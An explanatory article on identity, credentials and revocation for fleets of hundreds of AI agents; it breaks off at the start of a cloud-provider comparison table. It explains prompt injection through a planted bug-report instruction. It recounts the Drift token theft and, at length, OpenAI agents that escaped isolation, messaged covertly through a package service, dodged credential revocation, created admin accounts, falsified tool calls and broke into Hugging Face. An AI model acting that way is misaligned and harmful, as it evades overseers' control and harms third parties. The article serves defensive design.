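# Identity, permissions and revocation for fleets of hundreds of AI agents

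## What is an agent fleet, and what does its control plane do?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the next step towards a goal and uses tools to carry it out. The tools may let it read files, run commands, change code, query a database, send messages or spend money. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) defines agents as "identified and authorized software that uses language models to interact with external resources". It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in to online services. Some companies now run fleets of hundreds or thousands of agents. The control plane is the set of systems they need to track which agents are running, see what each one can do, and reliably halt them.

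An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own context (the text available to the model), tools and task. Many instances can run the same model, so the model's name is not enough to identify a particular instance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, notes that tasks sharing a model can have different identities and permissions. A fleet is all the agent instances that one organisation runs at the same time on shared infrastructure.

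Within a fleet, an orchestrator is an agent or program that starts other agents, called workers, and gives them tasks. The orchestrator doesn't have to contain a model. For example, in the "dynamic workflows" feature of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic's model Claude writes a script for the task, and a separate runtime executes the script in the background and starts the workers. A person can read the script before it runs, whereas an orchestrator that is itself an agent decides while it works how many workers to start and what to tell them.

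### Fleet sizes in 2026

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives a range of tens to hundreds of parallel workers in a single session. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time during August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the figure as "over 30,000". Anthropic also said that its monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or roughly 370 a second. If the agents on that platform made all of them, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

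Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran a fleet for about a week to build a web browser from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents working on the project at once and writing over a million lines of code. In January, Fortune (2026) likened the arrangement to a software team. The fleet's exact size is less certain. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) gives a peak of several hundred agents for most runs, while an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison puts the browser run's peak at about 2,000. The week's work took 10 million tool calls, or about 17 a second on average.

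The third case is smaller and better documented. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. He ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. For the translation itself, he ran 64 Claude instances at a time, in four groups of 16. The project peaked at 695 commits (saved changes to the code) in one hour. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

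All of these counts come from the companies themselves, which may not count agents the same way. One count includes instances that are waiting for a compiler to finish, but others may not.

### One run from start to finish

Cursor arrived at its present design after several failures, the first of which shows why large fleets have orchestrators. Lin's team began with agents that had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Agents held the file's lock for too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. They also avoided hard tasks. The team then separated planning from execution.

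A run now begins when a person writes down a goal. The orchestrator, called the root planner, examines the code and breaks the whole goal into specific tasks, but writes no code itself. If one part of the goal is large enough, the root planner starts a subplanner for it, and that subplanner can start its own.

Each task goes to a worker. To start a worker, the system launches a process, gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, and provides a separate copy of the code. Many useful tools require a login, so a worker usually also needs a credential, which is data, such as a key, certificate or token, that a program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that lets its holder use named services within stated limits. Letting a worker inherit whatever credentials the orchestrator or the person's own computer already holds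 is quick, but it is more careful to have a separate service issue each worker its own credential.

The worker then runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to run the tests in a certain folder. The program around the model, which engineers call the harness, makes the call and attaches the credential. The service checks the credential, does the work and returns a result. The harness adds that result to the model's context, which the model uses to write its next request. Because the model never accesses the network directly, any control that blocks an agent's action has to sit in the harness, on the machine where the worker runs, in the service, or on the path between them.

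A Cursor worker finishes its part in a task by writing a single handoff that describes what it did and any concerns or departures from the plan. The system delivers this to the planner that set the task. Lin explains that a planner still receives handoffs after it has judged its own work done, and can plan more work in response. A worker's effects can also outlast it. Zhou and Zhang mention delegated agents that carry on after the parent agent has changed its plan, and retries that repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. A long task may also outlast the access token it started with, and the harness then has to obtain a new one.

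### Who is this, and what may it do?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. South combines the two in the question that any service faces: may this agent perform this action, on behalf of this person or organisation, at this time?

A system must authenticate both the agent's software and the person for whom it acts, and it must capture which permissions that person wants to delegate. South observes that agents currently often act indistinguishably from their users. When this happens, a service may correctly authenticate the user but learn nothing about the agent.

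Permission to read a document does not include permission to send it to somebody, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Similarly, a tool's presence on an agent's list shows only that the agent can call it, not that the agent is authorised to use it. The Bun project had trouble with this difference about two minutes after starting on all 1,448 source files. One instance ran `git stash`, which sets unsaved changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then an instance ran a hard reset, which discards them. The instances were working in the same copy of the code and interfering with one another's work. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the instances' instructions, and the work continued. Because the rule was only text in a prompt, it changed what the instances tried to do, but they could still run the commands.

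### The control plane's five jobs

Engineers took the term "control plane" from computer networks, where one set of systems works out the routes and another moves the traffic. For a fleet of agents it covers the systems that do five things:

1. Register: keep a current list of agent instances, with the task of each and the person or orchestrator that started it.
2. Issue: give each agent the credentials it needs. Whether an identity should belong to the model, the program, the instance or the task is a design choice of its own.
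3. Decide: settle whether a given agent may take a given action.
4. Record: keep an account of who did what, and under whose authority.
5. Stop: withdraw credentials and bring running work to an end.

The agents do their work outside the control plane, in code repositories, build machines, databases and payment systems. In a small fleet, this division may be only conceptual. Cursor ran each of its fleets on one large machine, and the same harness that ran the agents also logged their messages and actions with timestamps. The argument for a real separation is that a dozen services that each set their own rules will set them differently. South recommends that services hand authentication and authorisation over to a dedicated server, so that administrators can set policy in one place. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) goes further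 by having one component make each decision and existing controls on the network, the identity system, the machine and the data enforce it. The paper is a preprint by a single author at Kamiwaza, which sells products in this area, and the design has not yet been fully tested with live agents.

A central control plane can become a bottleneck. Cursor had a similar problem with an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everybody's work. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it. The delay depends largely on what each check involves. Tallam's prototype, which applies fixed rules, takes a few millionths of a second per decision. Mint reports that at Anthropic an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 out of a billion. A second system reads the records afterwards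 and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

Stopping agents is the job that has lately drawn the most attention outside the field, largely because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Four hundred agents and twelve services

Suppose a company wants to make a large change to its software. One orchestrator starts 400 coding agents. They share 12 internal services, including the code repository, the build system, the package registry and a test database. Each agent makes one tool call every five seconds, so the fleet makes 80 calls a second, or 288,000 an hour.

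The numbers are invented. Eighty calls a second is nearly five times the average of Cursor's week-long run, which probably had more agents. But averages over a week or a month include a lot of waiting, so 80 is a fair guess for a busy hour.

Even in this mid-sized fleet, each of the five jobs involves a fair amount of work. There are 4,800 pairings of an agent with a service, and each needs a decision about what the agent may do there. The record grows by nearly seven million entries a day if the pace holds. A one-second check would use up a fifth of the five seconds between an agent's calls. The 400 agents are also replaced quickly. If a worker lasts ten minutes and the orchestrator replaces each one that ends, 40 new workers appear every minute. Each needs a register entry and a credential, and both must later be removed.

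### Employees, ordinary services and agents

Companies already manage identities for people and ordinary software, and much of what they have learned applies to agents. South writes that an agent calling an outside service is fundamentally a client application, and that the established principles for client applications apply to it too. But an agent resembles an employee in some respects and a service in others. An employee gets an account on the first day, keeps it for years and works at human speed. A payroll service works much faster, but it makes only the calls its programmers wrote into it, so a security team can list its permissions in advance.

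Agents come and go far more quickly than staff. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's data on Claude Code show that the median stretch of work without human intervention was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in January 2026, though it had nearly doubled since October. These stretches are at best a rough guide to how long an instance exists, and some agents run for much longer. Short lifetimes are also not unique to agents, since cloud software has for years started and discarded copies of itself within seconds.

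In conventional cloud software, the code fixes which component calls which. Zhou and Zhang describe agents as putting that sequence together at run time, from text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has just read. In their example, an assistant must prepare a report from approved records, and can either process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another party, a possibility that whoever approved the task may never have considered. Tallam adds that a series of steps can together leak confidential data even when each step is permitted on its own.

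Agents also start other agents. A person may delegate to a planner, the planner to a worker, and the worker to a tool that calls yet another agent. According to Tallam, existing authorisation software typically looks at the most recent caller and loses the rest of the chain. The number of agents is also hard to predict, and the load on a control plane can depend on the wording of a prompt. When Lin told planners to generate "many tasks", they produced only a few, but when he asked for 20 to 100, they became far more ambitious.

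## What goes wrong when agents share credentials and services?

The quickest way to start the 400 coding agents in the example is to give them all the same key. The company creates one account, `build-agents`, that can use all 12 services, and the harness attaches the account's key to every call. The orchestrator can then start a worker without requesting a credential, and nobody has to remove one when the worker ends. This arrangement has four weaknesses, which may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

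One problem with sharing an account is that nobody can tell from the logs which agent acted. Each service records the account behind a call, so after a busy hour the logs hold 288,000 entries that all name `build-agents`. If one of those calls deleted a table in the test database, its entry gives the time and the shared account, but not the agent. A network address sometimes narrows the search, but when a whole fleet runs on one large machine, as Cursor's did, all the calls may come from one address. Somebody then has to search the agents' own transcripts for the call.

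The shared key also gives every agent all the rights that any agent in the fleet needs. One agent has to read and change code to rename functions, another has to publish packages to prepare a release, and a third has to empty the test database to test a new data format. Because the key must permit all of this, the agent that renames functions can also publish packages. If each agent needs three of the 12 services, the fleet needs 1,200 of the 4,800 possible agent-service pairings, but the key allows all of them.

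Revocation means withdrawing a credential or permission before it expires. If 400 workers share one key and the company revokes it because one of them misbehaves, the other 399 lose access at the same moment, some halfway through a change. Any other program that uses the key will fail as well. These failures give the person on duty a reason to delay revoking the key. Killing only the misbehaving worker's process is less disruptive, but somebody has to know which process it is. If the worker has already copied the key elsewhere, the copy works until the key expires or the company revokes it.

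Agents that share services can also interfere with one another. One agent may fill the build queue and make the others wait, overwrite a table that another is using, or leave a file that another reads and acts on. The shared key is only part of the cause. The Claude instances in the Bun project, for example, needed separate copies of the code, and separate keys would not have helped them.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

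An agent with the shared key sends it with every call, whatever the call is for, so it never has to choose which of its rights to use. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that a program has merely by running. It is common in ordinary computing, where a program on a laptop can usually open any file that the person who started it can open. This becomes dangerous when a program with such rights acts on somebody else's request.

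*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file in a system directory. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

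A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using.

The obvious repairs didn't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the same directory exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

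Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are credentials that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Hardy worked for a company whose operating system used this design, so he wasn't a neutral judge of it. He warned that in some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms, the combined disadvantages outweighed the benefits.

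An agent can become a confused deputy by reading text that contains instructions. Suppose one of the 400 agents is fixing a bug from a customer's report, and the report tells the reader to attach a settings file from the test database. The agent doesn't need the database for its task, but the shared key opens it. If the agent follows the instruction, the database accepts the key and returns the file. Planting such text is called prompt injection. Agents are more exposed to this kind of confusion than the compiler was, because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one body of text, while the compiler received the file name in a place reserved for file names.

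Semgrep, which sells security software, predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates". A separate, narrower key would keep this agent out of the database, but the planted sentence could still lead it to misuse the rights it needs, such as the right to change code.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Salesloft's customers could connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep records about their own customers. They connected it through OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder give an application a token instead of a password. Drift therefore held tokens for many companies' systems.

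Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous Salesforce accounts. The theft began no later than August 8, 2025, and continued until at least August 18. Their advisory, published by Google, doesn't give a number of victims, but Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Google gave the same figure to The Hacker News for *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). Some of these organisations may not have lost data.

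These companies shared the program that held their OAuth tokens. Each connection had its own token, whereas the 400 agents share one key, but separate tokens gave little protection once a thief could take many together. The attacker also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but the limits on each token kept any account not set up to work with Drift out of reach.

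On August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token for Salesforce. This disconnected Drift from Salesforce for every customer, including any whose data the attacker had not touched. The attacker had also searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud, and revoking the Drift tokens did not disable those. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to look for these credentials and replace each one.

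### When a shared credential is reasonable

Sharing is nevertheless common and sometimes sensible. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, can give running software a "managed identity" so that programmers don't have to store a password in it. One type belongs to a single resource, such as a virtual machine, while another can serve many resources. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* calls the shareable type "more efficient in a broader range of scenarios", partly because it can outlast the machines that use it. A newer copy of the guidance presents the choice as a way to reduce administrative work.

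A company may also face a limit on how fast it can create identities. Azure caps the number of create operations, according to Microsoft's *Managed identities for Azure resources frequently asked questions*. At the example's rate of new workers, giving each one its own identity would mean creating 2,400 identities an hour, whereas a shared identity only has to be created once.

A post on Microsoft's community site about ordinary cloud software recommends using separate identities for development, testing and production, and assigning a clear owner to any identity that several workloads share. It also recommends granting permissions on particular resources instead of the whole subscription.

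Sharing credentials is easiest to justify when agents do read-only work in a sealed environment. Suppose that all 400 agents read the same set of public manuals and each returns a summary. Their machines cannot reach the internet, and the shared key gives access only to the manuals. Every agent needs the same rights, so none has more than it needs. No call changes anything, so it matters less which agent made it, and the company can stop the whole batch and start again, losing little work.

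This holds only if the environment is really sealed and the service is really read-only. A service that lets its users look things up may also let them leave data behind, for instance in a cache or a list of recent requests.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's test environment was meant to have much the same safeguards. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access. The agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential "by design".

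The isolation failed, and between July 11 and July 13 agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most were not involved.

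Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had six days at OpenAI and covered only June 26 to July 13. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, but they checked what they could.

The package service was not designed to keep its users apart, and agents could see that others were installing packages even before any of them tried to communicate. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving notes for one another there. OpenAI writes that they used the shared credential, which was meant for fetching packages, and didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

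OpenAI had several chances to respond:

- On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- Late on July 4 the agents' activity overloaded the package service and made it unavailable. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
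- Over July 5 and 6 OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought a rebuilt service online. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.
- On July 8 agents were exchanging messages through the service again.

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes the July revocation as an attempt to stop the agents from posting. It failed partly because the agents found another way to write in the service, by creating folders and using the messages as their names. Revoking credentials could not block this method because that part of the service didn't require a login, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI.

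The agents that did this were also new instances. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been in training while the earlier message board existed. Deleting the old messages and revoking the old credentials therefore did not change the model's tendency to communicate this way.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them.

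Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response, which suggested that it and OpenAI were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, which supported the connection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and had begun a wider replacement as a precaution.

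### What separate identities would have changed

Separate identities would have helped most in establishing which agent did what. The agents chose their own names on the message board, and on July 13 one reported that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that had published signing keys, and 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but it didn't link that name to an instance that OpenAI had started. One agent also seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

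At first, the investigators had similar difficulty telling whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they could trace messages back through about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and none with times for individual actions. They estimate that the whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit.

If each instance had had its own credential, the package service could have recorded which instance sent each request that required a login. That record would have needed to be stored where agents could not alter it, because they had held administrator rights over the package service. Agents had also falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though only as small, obvious tests.

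With separate credentials, OpenAI could also have cut off the agents in one evaluation and left other research workloads connected. But responders didn't need better credentials to stop the evaluation behind the activity. They already knew on June 27 which one it was, and the staff on duty judged that it could continue. OpenAI is now developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

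A service that can tell its users apart can limit how many requests each one makes, which might have prevented the overload on July 4. Identity alone would not have stopped the messages, because an agent with its own name can still read a folder list that the service shows to everyone. The agents also interfered with one another's work. They adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared files, but these were only conventions. One agent thought somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, and another gave the rest about 40 seconds to object before it took a risky step.

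Giving each agent its own identity does not fix software flaws either. A service that wrongly accepts a request can do so even when the agent is properly identified. A flaw may even let an agent create new identities. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

OpenAI's credentials also could not have protected another company's leaked keys. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. Each credential identified its Hugging Face owner, no matter which agent used it. OpenAI could revoke its agents' access to its own services, but it had to ask Hugging Face to revoke the leaked credentials.

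## What should have an identity: the model, the agent program, the running instance or the task?

OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials that identified people, not agents. A company that wants to give its agents their own credentials must first decide what those credentials should identify: the model, the agent program (a particular version of the harness, instructions and tool list), the running instance, or the task. The choice affects whether the company can attribute an action to somebody, restrict what happens next, and revoke access without stopping unrelated work.

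All 400 coding agents in the example may run the same model, so the model's name can't tell them apart. It is more useful for setting limits. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that restrict which models an agent and its sub-agents may run. Blocking a model altogether makes sense when the fault lies in the model, as it partly did with the message board at OpenAI, but for most other faults it would stop far too many agents.

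An identity for the agent program lets a company give every copy the same permissions and withdraw them together. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity service for agents, a template called a blueprint serves this purpose. In Microsoft's example, three sales assistants, one each for large companies, smaller businesses and startups, come from one blueprint, so an administrator can disable all three at once. The program's version matters too, because if version 3.2 has a faulty instruction, the company will want to stop it and leave version 3.1 running. But a log that records only the program doesn't distinguish between 400 copies running version 3.2.

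An instance identity lets the company find one worker among the 400 and cut it off. But a worker in the example lasts about ten minutes, so it has usually ended by the time somebody reads its identity in the log. The identity alone doesn't show who was responsible for the worker or why it ran.

A task identity shows why an instance is acting. When an instance crashes and the orchestrator gives its task to another, both have the same task identity, and the company can withdraw the task from whichever is still running. But if two instances on the same task overwrite each other's files, the task identity won't show which instance made which change.

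A fleet therefore needs several linked identifiers, including one for a human owner, but each agent can still log in under one name. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires exactly one identifier for each agent and lets the agent's credential carry other attributes. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In a fleet, the running instance can have that one identifier, and the company can record everything else as attributes of the instance.

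### One worker's record

A record for one of the 400 workers might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Instance | `spiffe://build.example/worker/7f41c09e` |
| Owner | Build tools team |
| Started by | Orchestrator `a20d`, at an engineer's request |
| Program | `refactor-worker` 3.2, with a hash of its harness, instructions and tool list |
| Model | The model's name and exact version |
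| Task | 0193: rename functions in the billing code |
| Attempt | 2, after instance `c3e85b17` crashed |
| Machine | `build-07` |
| Key | Fingerprint of the worker's public key |
| Credential | Issued 14:02:10, expires 14:12:10 |
| Status | Active |

A hash is a short value computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. If this worker deletes a table in the test database, the database's log identifies the instance, and the company can look up that instance in the record to find the task, the program version and the team to call. If version 3.2 turns out to be faulty, the company can also search the record for that version to find every instance to stop.

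Most of these fields can stay in the company's own register. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) gives each agent an identifier that has no meaning in itself and is never reassigned. A signed statement carries a few properties alongside it, such as the agent's groups and roles, and is valid for five minutes in the example. Services must match the identifier exactly and may not infer anything from its parts, so renaming an agent doesn't break anything.

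Carleton's draft addresses platforms that host many agents for one customer. The person who creates an agent often isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use, so all the agents share one credential. In Carleton's design, an administrator configures each service once to trust a particular issuer, and the service then accepts new agents without registering each one. If each of the example's 40 new workers a minute needs three services, this saves 120 registrations a minute. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is personal and doesn't represent the company's position, and most of its sections are still placeholders.

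### How a worker gets its first credential

A program usually has to present one credential to fetch another safely. Storing a password in every worker's files for this purpose would give the company one more shared secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this problem by giving running software an identity based on evidence of where and how it runs.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely deployed standard for such identities. A SPIFFE ID is a name like the one in the worker's record, made up of the organisation's domain and a path. SPIRE is software that issues certificates for these names. Each machine runs a small SPIRE program, which its makers call an Agent although it involves no AI; "helper" is a less confusing name. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains the process for a machine in Amazon's cloud:

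1. An administrator registers the worker program with a central SPIRE server. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with the properties that a process must have to receive it, such as its user account or its location on the disk.
2. The helper starts on the machine, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
3. The server checks with Amazon that the document is genuine. It then gives the helper a certificate of its own and the entries that apply to that machine.
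4. The helper requests certificates for those entries. The server signs them, and the helper stores them.
5. A worker starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection. The operating system tells the helper which process is asking, and the helper looks up that process's properties.
6. The helper compares the properties with the entries and returns the matching certificate.

Checking evidence about a machine or process in this way is called attestation. The worker never presents a password. Evertrust, which sells certificate software, includes the hash of the program's container image among the properties the helper can check, so a company can reserve an identity for one exact build. The system automatically renews the short-lived certificates before they expire, with a new key each time.

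The helper does need the server's public certificate in advance so that it can recognise the real server. That certificate isn't secret, but a false one could lead the helper to trust an impostor. For machines with no cloud platform to confirm their identity, SPIRE can use a join token, a single-use secret that the administrator gives to the helper.

Attestation establishes that a known program is running on a known machine. It can't establish that the agent is following its instructions, because a malicious instruction planted in a bug report could redirect the agent without changing the program, the machine or the certificate. Such an instruction could also cause the language model to reveal credentials, so Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to them, which means the harness has to hold them.

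### Why 400 workers may receive one name

Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, starts each program under a service account. Suppose all 400 workers run under the account `build-worker`, and the SPIRE entry requires only that account. Every worker then receives the same SPIFFE ID. Because the helper stores certificates in advance, two workers on the same machine may also receive the same certificate and key. The logs are hardly more informative than they were with the shared account `build-agents`, although a stolen credential now expires sooner.

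Copies of ordinary software can usually share one identity. The IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts* defines a workload as software that runs for a specific purpose, "potentially comprising one or more running instances". If a payroll service runs as ten identical copies, it seldom matters which copy answers a request, so one identity is enough for all ten. Copies of an agent program have different tasks and have read different text, so it matters a good deal which one acted.

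One remedy is to register every worker separately. Documentation for Grey Matter, a product that connects services, shows a SPIRE entry that requires the name of a single Kubernetes pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program. The entry's SPIFFE ID still names the whole service, so a fleet operator would have to add the worker's own identifier to it. The company in the example would create 40 entries a minute, deliver each to the right machine before the worker asks for its certificate, and remove it afterwards.

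It may be easier to let the workers share a SPIFFE ID for the program and exchange it for separate access tokens. A token service checks the shared certificate and issues each worker a token that names its instance and task. The service has to get those details from the orchestrator or the platform, because if it relied on the worker's own claim, one worker could request a token in another's name.

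Workers can also generate their own keys. If the register lists each key's fingerprint and the services log it, investigators can tell apart workers with the same name. This requires each worker to get a certificate for its own key instead of using a shared one from the helper's store.

### Tokens that need a key

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it, which is why Drift's tokens were so useful to the thief. Static API keys, the long-lived secrets that many programs use to log in, have the same weakness, which is partly why Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agents.

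The alternative is proof of possession, which prevents a thief who copies only the token from using it. The issuer binds the token to a cryptographic key by including the key's fingerprint. Whoever presents the token must then prove that they hold the matching private key, which they can do without revealing it by signing something.

Mutual TLS does this when the connection opens. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the server has to prove its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the service checks that the access token belongs to that certificate. This becomes difficult when a proxy or gateway sits between the client and the service. Kasselman and colleagues explain that these intermediaries often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the service receives the gateway's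 identity instead of the worker's.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the proof in each request instead. The client signs a message containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique number, and sends it with the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token. The proof passes through a gateway with the request, and a thief who captures it can't reuse it for a different address.

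Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes both methods in use for agents. Many other systems, including some of the newest, still rely on bearer credentials. One of SPIFFE's formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token, and Carleton's draft lists proof of possession as unfinished work. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

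A thief who steals both the token and its key can use the token. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware that can sign with a key but never releases it. Malware on the same machine might still request a signature, so the program that controls the hardware would accept requests only from processes it had started. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker where the operating system can't reliably trace a process's origin. An agent that follows a planted instruction is a harder problem, because it has the right key and its requests look genuine.

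### Which copy keeps the identity?

Agents are easy to copy, and a copy can carry the original's credentials. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend 100 units of money and then splits into two. If each copy inherits the full permission, the two can spend 200 in total, even though neither exceeds its own limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses this case to show why checking each agent separately isn't enough. The paper is about agents that change their own code, but the same problem arises whenever an orchestrator duplicates, replaces or restores a worker.

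Their solution separates an agent's code from its identity and its authority. They compute each new copy's identifier from its code and settings, its parent, and a sequence number that never repeats, so two copies with identical code have different identifiers. A central ledger records how much authority each copy has and how much it has used.

**Forks.** When an agent splits, the ledger disables the original and activates its children in a single step. The children divide what remains of the original's authority. If the original could spend B and had already spent d, the children's budgets must satisfy

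b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − d.

An agent that has spent 30 of its budget of 100 could leave 40 to one child and 30 to the other. A permission that only one agent may hold can pass to only one child.

When a new version replaces an old one, a single step activates the new version and disables the old one. If the company activated the new version first, a crash before it disabled the old one would leave both able to act.

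An agent restored from a snapshot (a saved state of an agent or machine) counts as a new instance, even if its code is identical to that of an earlier one. Restoring it does not bring back money that earlier instances spent or permissions that the company revoked. The ledger can record where the code came from, but this gives the new instance no rights.

If a connection fails during a payment, the worker can't tell whether the payment went through. Zhu and Wang give each payment request an identifier. When a worker retries a request with the same identifier, the ledger returns the original receipt and doesn't charge again. The ledger rejects a different request that reuses the identifier. If the worker has crashed, the orchestrator can start a new instance with a new key and record it as another attempt at the same task.

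Revoking a copy also revokes every copy descended from it. Each copy's entry lists markers for itself and all its ancestors, and the ledger keeps a list of the markers the company has revoked. The ledger permits an action only if no marker is on both lists. A copy that was offline during the revocation is therefore blocked at its next checked action. To let that copy continue, the company must issue a new grant that doesn't derive from the old one.

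Zhu and Wang prove that these rules hold if every relevant action passes through the ledger and its records are complete and genuine. Their prototype made the right decision in all 32 test cases, each run in two ways, and passed 16 simulated crash tests. However, they wrote the test cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify callers' signatures. It also forbids two active agents from holding the same permission at once, which would be unworkable for 400 workers if several had to change the same code repository. The general model can count how many agents share a permission, but they didn't test this in the prototype.

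Snapshots also weaken proof of possession. A snapshot of a virtual machine can include the keys in its memory, and if somebody restores it twice, both copies can produce valid signatures. Ganesan's design adds a counter that must rise with each use. If a service receives a number no higher than the last one, it treats the credential as cloned and revokes it. But the copy that acts first gets through, and the service can't tell which copy was the original. It is safer to discard the old keys when restoring a snapshot and have the worker attest again. Ganesan's design does something similar when an agent's session moves from a laptop to the cloud. The session gets a new credential, and the old key stays on the laptop.

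### What three cloud providers offer

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sell identity services for agents. The AWS entries in this comparison come mainly from AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, which is general guidance rather than a product manual.

| Product | What gets an identity | Who holds the key | How long it lasts | What an administrator can disable at once |
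|---|---|---|---|---|
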